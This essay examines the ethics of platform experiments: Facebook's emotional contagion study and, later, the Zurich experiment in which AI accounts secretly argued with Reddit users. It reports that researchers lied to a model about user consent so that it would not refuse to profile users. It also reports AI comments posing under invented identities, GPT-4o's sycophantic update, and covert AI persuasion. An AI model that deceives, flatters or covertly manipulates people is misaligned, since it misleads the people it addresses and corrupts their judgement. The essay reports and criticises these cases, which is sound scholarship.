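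The largest shift in emotional words was a fall of 0.1 percentage points in positive words, among people whose feeds showed fewer positive posts. The average person who posted wrote about 200 words that week, in about five updates, so the fall amounts to one positive word fewer for every five people. Across the whole group of 155,000, this comes to about 30,000 words. If a hundred million people had posted at the same rate and had the same treatment, they would have written about 20 million fewer positive words a week. Kramer and colleagues made a similar argument from scale, estimating that even their smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on Facebook in early 2013.

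The effect on how much people wrote was larger. People shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 per cent less, or six or seven fewer words each. This result had the most obvious commercial use, since the researchers had also described the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging.

### Words are not moods

Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' emotions online "influence our own moods", but they measured only the words people used. Their program, LIWC, looks for single words, so it scores "not happy" as positive and cannot tell whether someone is cheerful or just being polite. Puschmann and Bozdag note that LIWC's makers first tested it on diaries and other long personal texts, and status updates are much shorter. Panger describes an earlier study in which Kramer compared LIWC scores with people's own ratings of their life satisfaction. That study used an average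 of 244 updates per person, whereas the emotion experiment had about five.

A huge sample cancels out random error in a measure like this, but not a consistent bias. Someone who sees mostly gloomy posts may hold back good news out of tact, or copy the tone of the feed, without feeling any different. The researchers replied that mimicry could not explain everything, because people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words. But Panger pointed out that hiding positive posts also raises the proportion of negative ones. Suppose a feed of 100 posts has 47 positive, 22 negative and 31 neutral ones, and the software hides half of the positive posts. Negative posts now make up 29 per cent of what remains, up from 22, so mimicry could lead people to use both fewer positive words and more negative ones.

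People who accused Facebook of making users sad had only the word counts as evidence, and so did people who said the effect was trivial. An average change of a fifth of a word per person could also mean either that everybody shifted slightly or that most people did not react and a few reacted strongly. As far as the paper shows, nobody screened out people with depression, and there must have been many among several hundred thousand users.

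### How the duty to ask disappeared

The paper dealt with consent in two sentences. Kramer and colleagues wrote that because software did the counting and no researcher read any text, the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, to which every user agrees before opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". This argument addresses only privacy. A data policy covers what a company does with information about its users, but the experiment also changed the information they received. A person could be happy for Facebook to count her words without agreeing to let it hide her friends' bad news.

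The agreement fell short of informed consent in other ways. Users knew they were dealing with Facebook, but they did not know that Cornell was involved or what the study's purpose and method were. They could refuse only by leaving the site, and they had been given no reason to leave. Commenters on Retraction Watch, a site that tracks problems in scientific publishing, added that the Washington Post had questioned whether the policy in force in January 2012 covered research.

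Cornell's review board could have caught this, but it decided that the project did not fall under the university's programme for protecting research subjects, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for its own internal purposes. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper for *PNAS*, told The Atlantic that the authors' letter said Cornell had approved the work on the grounds that they were using a "pre-existing dataset". That description suits a scholar analysing records that somebody else has already collected, but it fits this case badly. According to the paper's own list of contributions, all three authors designed the research, and Kramer alone carried it out and analysed the data. The Cornell researchers therefore seem to have helped plan the experiment before the dataset existed, and not to have analysed the data afterwards. However, "designed" may have meant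 planning the analysis, and some Retraction Watch commenters asked for a timeline, which would settle the matter.

The Common Rule did not apply to Facebook. Inder Verma, the editor-in-chief of *PNAS*, wrote that the rule did not prevent the authors from using data that a private company had already gathered. But *PNAS* requires its authors to follow the rule, so his statement that Facebook's practices "may have involved" departures from it was awkward. Each institution had a defensible reason for leaving the question of consent to another, and none of them asked it. One Retraction Watch commenter concluded that psychologists could in future hand their unethical data collection to companies.

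If a review board had examined the experiment, it might still have allowed it without advance consent, under the Belmont Report's conditions for withholding information. Warning people that their feed was about to become gloomier would have spoiled the test. Reviewers could have disagreed about whether the risk was minimal. There was no plan for informing people afterwards, but one would have been easy to make, because Facebook assigned users by ID number and could have worked out which users had lost which kind of post.

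It is less clear that the experiment was necessary. A few months before the *PNAS* paper, Kramer had co-written *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014), which studied the same subject without altering anyone's feed. Bad weather changes the mood of what people write, and the paper found that rain in one city also changed the posts of friends in cities where it was dry. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) also avoided intervening, by observing what Twitter users saw and then wrote, and gave the ethical problems of the Facebook study as a reason. Both methods still depend on reading emotion from text, and observing Twitter users gives weaker evidence of cause than randomising a feed. But Kramer knew from the rain study how to investigate much the same question without intervening.

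### What angered people

*Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) collected all 2,790 comments that readers had left on 20 news articles about the experiment and sorted them by theme. The method reaches people who would never fill in a survey about research ethics, including many who did not use Facebook. But it also favours people who like to argue online, and the articles all came from American and British publishers. The researchers did not count how often each complaint appeared, so the study does not show which was most common.

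Many commenters were upset to learn that Facebook ran experiments at all, and had little interest in the particular hypothesis. They thought of Facebook as a place to keep up with friends and family. "At least lab rats get paid in chow," one wrote. Others asked what the company had been testing in the two years since the experiment. Hardly anyone discussed the possible benefits of the research, although it was partly meant to find out whether Facebook makes people unhappy.

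Other commenters had not known that software selected and ordered the feed, or had assumed that it did so by some neutral standard. For them, the experiment was the first evidence of something that went on every day. Some worried about the posts that had disappeared. A friend might have announced a birth or asked for help and got no answer, and neither person would have known why. This complaint has merit because a consent form for readers would not have covered the friends whose posts Facebook hid. The ordinary ranking software also buries posts, so the wrong lies in burying them deliberately because of the emotion they expressed.

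Commenters said more about the suggestion that Facebook had deliberately made people sad than about the group whose feeds became happier. One person asked what would have happened if a user had been close to suicide. Commenters also imagined rigged elections and docile consumers, though the effects in the paper come nowhere near supporting those fears.

A third set of commenters was not surprised. Some despised Facebook and told its users to wise up or leave. Others saw nothing wrong, since companies constantly test their products and advertisers have always tried to influence people's feelings. Hallinan and colleagues concluded that people disagreed about what Facebook is, and that no single fix would have satisfied them all. They were more confident that commenters did not accept terms of service as consent to research.

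In a Guardian reader poll at the time, 61 per cent of respondents were surprised by the experiment, 84 per cent had lost trust in Facebook and 66 per cent were thinking of closing their accounts. Readers chose whether to take part, so the poll probably overrepresents those who were angry. Still, the results suggest that the experiment lacked descriptive legitimacy among people who followed the story.

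### Sixty-one million voters

Facebook had already run a much larger and more consequential experiment. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, it placed a message at the top of users' feeds that encouraged them to vote, pointed to nearby polling places and offered an "I Voted" button. Some people also saw pictures of friends who had clicked it. Puschmann and Bozdag recount that the experiment covered 61 million users, and that the researchers estimated the version with friends' pictures raised turnout by about 340,000 votes. That is roughly one extra vote for every 180 people in the experiment, compared with one missing word for every five people in the emotion study. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) reported in *Social influence and political mobilization* that a repeat during the 2012 presidential election also increased voting.

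Nobody gave specific consent to this either, yet it caused nothing like the outcry of 2014. So the anger was not proportional to the size of the effect, and lack of consent alone was not enough to cause it.

One plausible difference is that people could see the voting message. They could tell what Facebook wanted them to do, and they could ignore the message if they found it annoying. Facebook hid the fact that some users saw a different version or none, but it didn't hide its attempt to influence them. Far more people also approve of voting than of making strangers gloomy.

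Another Facebook study helps to separate these explanations. In research published in 2012, company scientists randomly blocked some status updates from the feeds of a pool of about 250 million users to learn how news travels between acquaintances. Like the emotion experiment, it hid friends' posts without users' knowledge. Puschmann and Bozdag brought it up in 2014 because criticism had focused on the later, smaller study. The difference in reaction suggests that the subject matter counted for a great deal, and that people minded Facebook interfering with their emotions more than with their feeds. The comparison is rough, though, because a reporter may simply have noticed one study and not the other.

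The voting experiment may deserve more concern than it got. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, argued that a company able to get people to the polls could also affect which candidate wins, without changing anyone's mind, by reminding only one side's supporters to vote. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, a 2026 experiment on a Facebook simulator, gives some idea of what such reminders can do. Among 267 people who saw reminders, the number who had heard of a coming special election rose from 55 to 131. In a group of the same size that saw no reminders, it rose from 44 to 50. Selective reminders on a real platform would be hard to notice from outside, because each user would see only an ordinary civic message or an ordinary feed.

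### "The feed is always manipulated"

Defenders of the experiment pointed out that its effects were small. Their better argument was that Facebook's engineers already decide every day what people see in the News Feed, and could have hidden sad posts from everybody without asking anyone. If users accept that, it seems odd to object when the company tries the change on some of them first and measures what happens.

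Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tested whether people object to a randomized comparison of two policies, known as an A/B test, even when they accept each policy on its own. In their first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to reduce infections with a safety checklist. Some read that he prints it on doctors' badges, some that he puts up posters, and some that he assigns patients at random to one or the other to see which works better. On a scale from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, the badges scored 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment scored 2.74. Across 16 studies and 5,873 people, a similar gap appeared in settings from genetic testing to driverless cars, though not in a scenario about basic income. The gap was as large among health professionals as among the public.

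In the four studies where the researchers sorted people's explanations, 18 per cent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, although nobody had asked those patients either. About a quarter of those who read about an experiment objected to treating people as guinea pigs or to experimenting as such. Meyer and colleagues count the Facebook case among the controversies that fit this pattern. They think the reaction does harm because it tempts managers to impose untested policies or to test them in secret.

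Berkeley Dietvorst, Robert Mislavsky and Uri Simonsohn disputed the statistics in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019). They imagine a test of two desserts, one with dairy and one with peanuts. If 30 per cent of diners cannot eat dairy and another 30 per cent cannot eat peanuts, 30 per cent will object to each dessert and 60 per cent to the experiment, even though nobody dislikes experiments. The right comparison is between a person's view of the experiment and the same person's view of the worse option, meaning the one they like less. Meyer's participants had each seen only one scenario, so Dietvorst and colleagues paired answers statistically, using 99 new respondents to estimate how closely the two ratings go together. In the seven settings they re-analysed, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the worse options 3.44. They thought the descriptions were at fault in the other two settings. The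 hospital director, for instance, appears to withhold a life-saving poster from some patients only when he runs the test.

The same three researchers had run six studies of their own on companies, reported in *Critical condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019). People accepted an experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they rejected the experiment too, but less strongly than they rejected the policy.

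Meyer's group then asked the same people about both policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, found that in four of five scenarios the 1,955 participants rated the experiment below even their less favoured policy. About a quarter objected to the experiment but to neither policy. But 37 per cent thought the experiment was the best of the three choices, so opinion was more divided than hostile.

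Later attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, presented seven replications with 5,200 participants and concluded that the original results do not extend far. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the one exact replication among the seven had reproduced the effect perfectly, and that the other six had changed several features of the scenarios at once, so a failure could not be traced to any one of them. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public during the Covid-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28 and 57 per cent rated the experiment below both alternatives. The average aversion was negligible for trials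 of Covid drugs and vaccines, perhaps because nobody thought doctors already knew the answer.

On balance, a sizeable minority of people seem to dislike experiments as such, at least in medicine, though how many depends heavily on how the experiment is described. This dislike can explain some of the comments about lab rats, but it does not explain away the revolt against Facebook, because users would not have accepted both of the policies that the emotion experiment compared. If Facebook had announced that it would permanently hide, for everyone, up to nine in ten of the posts in which people's friends sounded happy, users would surely have been furious. By the standard of *Critical condition*, the experiment was unacceptable because one of its arms was, not because Facebook assigned users at random.

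The researchers' own hypotheses also implied that the experiment stood to harm one group of users, through a change Facebook did not intend to keep. If emotions are contagious, people who lost positive posts would feel worse. If happy posts depress their readers, people who lost negative posts would feel worse, because what remained was proportionally happier. Meyer and colleagues could answer that, under the second hypothesis, the ordinary feed was already harming everyone, and only a test could show it. That is a good reason to run the test but a poor reason to hide it from the participants.

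Consistency is also a flawed defence, because someone who objects to the test but not to the untested change can become consistent by objecting to both. Many of the commenters Hallinan and colleagues studied did this once they learned how the feed worked. Pointing out that Facebook manipulates the feed every day reassured people who already knew it, but gave the others something else to object to.

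### Consent from a billion people

A company could not ask a billion people for consent to every test, and most tests, such as trying a different shade of blue, do not need it. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, a review of research methods, notes that users are rarely aware of platform tests. It treats the risk as usually minimal, but advises researchers who study sensitive topics or use deceptive methods to work on a site they control, where they can obtain consent or explain the study afterwards.

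Academic boards have not always drawn the line there. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads* used Meta's testing tool to compare advertisements for Covid-19 vaccination in six countries. The University of Texas at Austin's board let the study proceed without consent because Meta handled all individual data and gave the researchers only totals. That reason again concerns privacy. Waiving consent may be right for a visible advertisement with a public health message, but the same reasoning would have allowed the emotion experiment.

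Hallinan and colleagues suggest asking users whether they are willing to take part in research in general, without revealing the design of each study, or at least letting them opt out while keeping their accounts. If only 1 per cent of a billion users agreed, that would still supply ten million volunteers, more than fourteen times as many as the emotion experiment had, which answers the usual objection that too few would agree. Volunteers would differ from other users, probably by trusting the company more, so results from them might not hold for everyone. For a study of whether a feed depresses people, that limitation is worth accepting because it keeps out those who would have refused. Asking for consent might even have improved the science. Panger proposed prompting people on their phones to report how they felt, which would measure mood much better than word counts, and researchers cannot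 do that without people knowing they are being studied.

Companies now also test AI assistants on their users, varying the assistant's manner. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI wrote the following week, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the update could also validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response, released the update to everyone and began withdrawing it three days later.

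The episode supports part of Meyer's case. The small test exposed far fewer people than the release did, and the complaints were about the release. But the test failed for the same kind of reason as the word counts. OpenAI measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery, so flattering answers scored well. OpenAI then said it would sometimes add an opt-in trial phase before a launch, which suggests users in the earlier test had not chosen to take part.

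Volunteers who know they are trying a new version of an assistant may notice its faults sooner, but they will also be on their guard. A company that wants to know how flattery affects unsuspecting people will therefore sometimes have reason not to warn them. The Belmont conditions would then require the company to tell them afterwards. This would be more useful than telling Facebook users months later that their feeds had been gloomier, which they could do nothing about. A user who learns that the assistant was unusually agreeable in the week she asked it whether to leave her job can still ask somebody else.

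## Persuasion and manipulation: AI accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, members of a debating forum on Reddit argued with accounts that posted AI-written comments. Unlike people who asked ChatGPT for advice while it was flattering them, they did not know that they were talking to a machine. Researchers at the University of Zurich had set up the accounts and were counting how often the comments changed somebody's mind. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and called it psychological manipulation. Whether they were right depends on what manipulation is and on what the accounts did.

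### How the accounts worked

The forum, r/changemyview, has almost four million members. A member posts an opinion and asks others to argue against it. If a reply makes the member reconsider, they award its writer a "delta", named after the Greek letter that stands for change in mathematics.

The researchers described their design in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software picked out new posts that a language model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and assigned each post at random to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models saw only the post. In the personalised treatment, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The "community aligned" treatment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had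 trained further on past comments that had won deltas.

For each post, the software generated sixteen replies, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content. The account then posted it after a delay, often about fifteen minutes, presumably so that it would not look automated.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the researchers' instructions for the guessing step. The researchers told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. None of the users had consented. The researchers most likely lied to stop the model from refusing, which suggests they knew the request would look objectionable otherwise.

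### Invented people

The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduced several of them. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape and gave his age and his abuser's. Another wrote "as a Black man" that Black people make much of being victims. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Others posed as a surrogate mother, doctors, lawyers and veterans.

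Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, pointed out that the planned instructions forbade the models to lie about facts but allowed them to make up a persona and past experiences.

Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of them. The accounts claimed an identity of their own in 42.9 per cent of these comments and some personal experience in 64.7 per cent. Earlier research on the same forum found that most human replies make no claim to authority.

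Jaidka and Ahmed also report that 46.1 per cent of the comments targeted the identity of the person addressed. This figure probably overstates how many comments were tailored, because their examples include one that merely mentions teenagers and another that mentions American tourists. The archive does not record which treatment produced each comment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the personalised comments used more false identities than the others.

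### Counting deltas

The researchers reported that 18 per cent of the personalised replies won a delta, compared with 17 per cent of the generic ones, 9 per cent of the community-aligned ones and 2.7 per cent of human replies. They described the AI as three to six times as persuasive as people, and ranked the personalised replies above 99 per cent of the forum's regular members.

The comparison with the average human gave the AI accounts an advantage, because the human average includes every direct reply to a post, even hasty ones, whereas each AI reply was the best of sixteen drafts. The ranking against regular members is fairer, and the researchers say their results held when they allowed for how quickly the accounts replied.

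A larger problem is that the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which cut the number of posts the accounts had commented on from 1,061 to 478. If people who disliked the replies or lost interest were more likely to delete their posts, the people who remained were easier to persuade than the average member. The researchers did not report whether they had also removed deleted posts from the human baseline. The Decoder's totals, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, give a success rate of 7.7 per cent. That rate isn't directly comparable with the draft's figures, since it counts every comment the accounts made, but it is a good reason not to quote 18 per cent as the accounts' general success rate.

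A delta is also weak evidence of a changed mind. People post on the forum because they are willing to reconsider, and a member can award a delta for one good point and still hold the same opinion afterward. Nobody followed up with members to see whether their views had changed. The design cannot separate the effect of an argument from the effect of the invented personal history presented with it.

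The profiling seems to have made little difference. The personalised and generic replies differed by about one percentage point, and their margins of error, 13 to 25 per cent and 12 to 23 per cent, overlap almost completely.

### What counts as manipulation

In the strict sense, persuasion means changing what people believe or do by giving them reasons they can weigh. Experimenters use the word more loosely for any change of attitude that follows a message, so their results alone cannot show whether a message persuaded people in the strict sense or manipulated them. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. Coercion means using a threat to leave someone no acceptable choice but to comply.

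Manipulation is harder to define because it leaves people a choice and need not involve a lie. Philosophers have proposed at least three accounts of it. On the bypassing account, a manipulator gets around a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. Jaidka and Ahmed adopt a version of this account, defining "epistemic manipulation" as the "structured activation of predictable inferential shortcuts". On the pressure account, a manipulator pushes people with something weaker than a threat, such as guilt or nagging. On the covert account, a manipulator hides the influence from its target.

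Everyday examples raise problems for all three. A father who sighs that his children never visit hides nothing, yet he may well be manipulating them. Flattery manipulates people without pressuring them. A photograph of a car crash may frighten drivers without giving them an argument, yet give them a more accurate sense of the danger.

If the account posing as a shelter worker was right that talk of "men against women" harms abused people, its readers got a true claim from someone who did not exist. They also reasoned sensibly, since a person who works with victims every day probably does know more about them. On a strict bypassing theory, they were not manipulated, because their judgement worked properly. This seems wrong, and the covert theory easily avoids it. The pressure theory better fits the account posing as a rape survivor, since most people would hesitate to contradict a victim about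 rape.

The AI account that posed as a shelter worker deceived readers about evidence. The researchers had a rule against lying about facts, but they didn't treat a speaker's identity as a fact, even though "I've seen it firsthand" is a reason to believe what follows. One reader of Retraction Watch objected that the source doesn't matter, because the words are what persuade people and everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym anyway. If that were so, claiming experience would have gained the accounts nothing, and the models could have left it out.

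A tailored but accurate message is harder to judge. Software might infer that a member is sixty, rural and conservative, and select true arguments that such people tend to find convincing. Good teachers adapt their explanations in a similar way. On the bypassing account, whether the message is manipulative depends on whether the software chose reasons that bear on the member's situation or fears that it could exploit. On the covert account, the message is manipulative in either case if the member does not know about the profile. That seems too strict for ordinary conversation, in which people adapt to each other without announcing it. The stronger objection to the profile concerns privacy, because the member wrote those hundred comments for other readers and other purposes.

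On the covert account, an openly labelled AI that is extremely persuasive is not manipulative unless its makers hide what they want it to achieve. It also puts no pressure on anyone who can close the window. On the bypassing account, whether it is manipulative depends on how it persuades. It engages readers' judgement if it offers a few relevant facts, but if it produces claims faster than anyone could check them, readers may give in to the quantity of evidence without assessing any of it, and labelling the AI does little to help them.

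The most useful definition of manipulation is therefore influence that bypasses a person's judgement, including by planting falsehoods. This definition also explains why manipulators so often hide, since people can correct for an influence they know about. By this definition, the comments that relied on an invented witness were manipulative, and the moderators' charge was fair. The definition applies less clearly to the comments that made an ordinary argument and claimed no personal experience. Those comments still deceived readers, because the forum banned undisclosed AI and members could assume a person had written them.

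### The ethics review and the revolt

A Zurich ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging". In non-binding advice, it told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers informed nobody until they had finished, and they broke the forum's rule on AI throughout.

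They nevertheless told the moderators that the university's review board had approved the study, and gave an approval number. The moderators added in *META*, their announcement to members (CMV Mod Team, 2025), that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their application to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting the board again. If so, the board never assessed the part of the experiment that involved profiling people.

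The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025 and offered to inform the members. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to advise against publication, apologise publicly, examine how the study had won approval and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The university's ethics commission replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator and would coordinate with online communities before such studies. It said it could not prevent publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal.

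After more than a month of this, the moderators told the members about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers, who then decided not to publish. As with Facebook's experiment, the protest came after the experiment was over and could affect only how the data was used. The researchers stayed anonymous, and one told a colleague about receiving dozens of death threats. Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced how the legal demands or the university's promised investigation ended.

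Casey Fiesler, who had studied the reaction to Facebook's experiment, thought that people took the Reddit experiment more personally. In The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), she and other scholars compared it unfavourably with Facebook's. Members had come to the forum to argue with people, and the moderators described it as "a decidedly human space". In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, a moderator said that the moderation team was happy to provide data to researchers who asked first, but would not accept the manipulation of members.

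### What experiments with volunteers found

Researchers have measured AI persuasion on a much larger scale with people who agreed to take part. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model information about the person added less than half a point, which fits the weak effect of profiling on Reddit. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

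The models persuaded people by making many claims. One version of GPT-4o, when instructed to use information, made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports similar results from experiments on elections in three countries. The models in those experiments relied on facts and evidence more than on psychological techniques, and models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports that the chatbots in these two studies often had larger effects than television advertisements.

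Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best human persuaders could match AI, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and prepared in advance. The researchers later let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion, compared with a chat on a neutral subject.

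| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words, while the AI's averaged 294. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

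All these participants had agreed to discuss the subject in question. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 registered American voters an AI assistant for everyday use. After four weeks, the assistant began to argue covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the conversation touched on something related. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. In a separate group, one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

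Part of the explanation is that 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never encountered the argument. Those who did moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The covert remarks about basic income were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. More exposure did not seem to help, since participants whose habits gave the assistant more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded.

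The Reddit accounts worked in conditions closer to an open conversation, since members had already raised the subject and asked for counterarguments. Even a reliable success rate on the forum would therefore be weak evidence of how persuasive a chatbot would be if it slipped in politics while helping someone plan a holiday.

### The researchers' defence

The Zurich researchers argued that their experiment was justified because AI persuasion is a real threat and only a covert field test could show how serious it is. They also said that the comments did little harm and that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

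Governments already use AI in covert influence campaigns, and the experiments with volunteers show that a capable model can change people's views substantially in a few minutes. According to *Zurich Uni's secret AI experiment manipulated Redditors' opinions*, the researchers also argued that malicious actors could already run such accounts on a larger scale. Knowledge about the danger is therefore valuable, but that doesn't give anyone permission to try the technique on strangers without asking them.

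The claim that only a field test would do is partly right. Shortly before the experiment became public, OpenAI had its models write replies to posts from the same forum and had testers judge how persuasive the replies were, without contacting the people who wrote the posts. The moderators cited this as the ethical alternative, and it would have been enough to find out whether AI can write arguments that readers rate as highly as human ones. But it couldn't measure changed minds, because a tester can find an argument persuasive without having held the opposite opinion and given it up.

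The result from Velez and colleagues strengthens the Zurich researchers' point, because the effect in everyday use was a tenth of the effect in a survey. But it also undermines their conclusion, because the field test used volunteers. Participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content, which may have made them more guarded and the effect smaller. That is a real loss of accuracy, but the Zurich design was also less accurate because it lost more than half of its posts and relied on deltas.

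The university sided with the researchers on harm. They said that a person had reviewed every comment and that none advocated a harmful position. The review was less careful than this suggests. The Decoder found an account that had argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. The reviewers also let through the account posing as a rape survivor, which replied to a post about sexual violence against men, a subject likely to attract real survivors.

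The harm extended beyond the people who received replies. Independent Tech Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) lists the impersonated groups, the forum and other researchers among those wronged. A reader who believed the AI account posing as a Black man received false evidence about what Black people think. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would now trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

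Nobody has measured how much distress or distrust the experiment caused, so calling the harm "minimal" was a guess. Fiesler took the members' reaction as proof of harm. If the truth about an experiment upsets the people in it, the experimenters are responsible. The researchers could reply that people were upset only because the moderators told them, but the American Anthropological Association made much the same argument against Boas when it censured him for exposing spies.

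The final premise is that disclosure would spoil the test, but researchers can reveal that a study is taking place without revealing who is a machine. In the contest with the debaters, participants had agreed to take part but did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants learned afterwards who their persuader had been. Researchers have even obtained consent for telling participants falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants agreed after reading that the information might be inaccurate, and those who had heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory received a correction before they left.

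Telling people they are talking to an AI may also matter less than the Zurich researchers assumed. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment with 955 people in which an AI that argued against their unfounded beliefs was effective whether or not they recognised it as AI. This may not hold on a forum that bans AI, or for a chatbot with an obvious political bias.

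The researchers could also have asked the moderators for permission. Members recognise the moderators as responsible for the forum, so their agreement would have come close to community consent. The moderators say they would have refused. One commenter on Retraction Watch, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested asking members whether they would accept this general kind of deceptive research, without telling them when it would happen. The commenter expected the members to refuse too, but said that expecting a refusal is never an acceptable reason for not asking.

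The Zurich researchers met one of the Belmont conditions for withholding information, because they planned to tell people afterwards. But their question did not require them to invent trauma or to hide the study's existence from everyone on the forum. They could have tested how well a model argues without personas.

### When nobody changes their mind

According to The Decoder's figures, more than 90% of the comments won no delta. If manipulation is wrong only because of its results, the researchers did not wrong most of the people they replied to. Defenders of Facebook's experiment made a similar argument when they pointed out that it changed about one word in a thousand of what users wrote.

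Someone who reads a survivor's story that was made up to persuade them, in a thread about sexual violence, has been deceived whether or not they change their mind. They may also have replied with something true about themselves. The software also guessed people's ethnicity and politics, which was an intrusion even if the reply persuaded no one.

This view does not make every white lie and sly advertisement a serious offence, because some wrongs are worse than others. The size of an effect can help determine how bad an act was without determining whether it was wrong. How bad it was also depends on what the influencer tried to do and what effect he or she could reasonably expect. A false claim about a rival candidate's arrest is worse than a false claim about a shampoo, even if both fail.

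The Zurich researchers' defence depended on their comments having had little effect, but their draft presented the accounts as more persuasive than any known benchmark of human ability. If those results were accurate, the accounts had changed more people's views without permission than their defence allowed for.

An effect's size also helps determine whether a review board can call a risk minimal, and a regulator with few staff should look first at the methods that work. The total effect depends on how many people the influence reaches. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion would have moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point. The margin of error runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so the true figure could be zero. Few individuals would notice a one-point shift, but it could decide a close referendum.

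A large persuasive effect is not wrong in itself. If a labelled AI gives people accurate and relevant evidence, they may change their minds completely and be better off. In the contest with the debaters, the AI's effect fell by about four points when it had to write at human length and speed, so that part came from producing more text than a person could. The extra text may be a problem if it overwhelmed people rather than informing them. Researchers could test this, for instance by giving participants time to check the claims and then asking for their views again.

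Even failed attempts at influence can do damage if people sense them. The participants whose assistant had covertly argued with them for eight weeks barely changed their views on basic income. But they were more likely than others to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it.

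## Modelling people without contacting them

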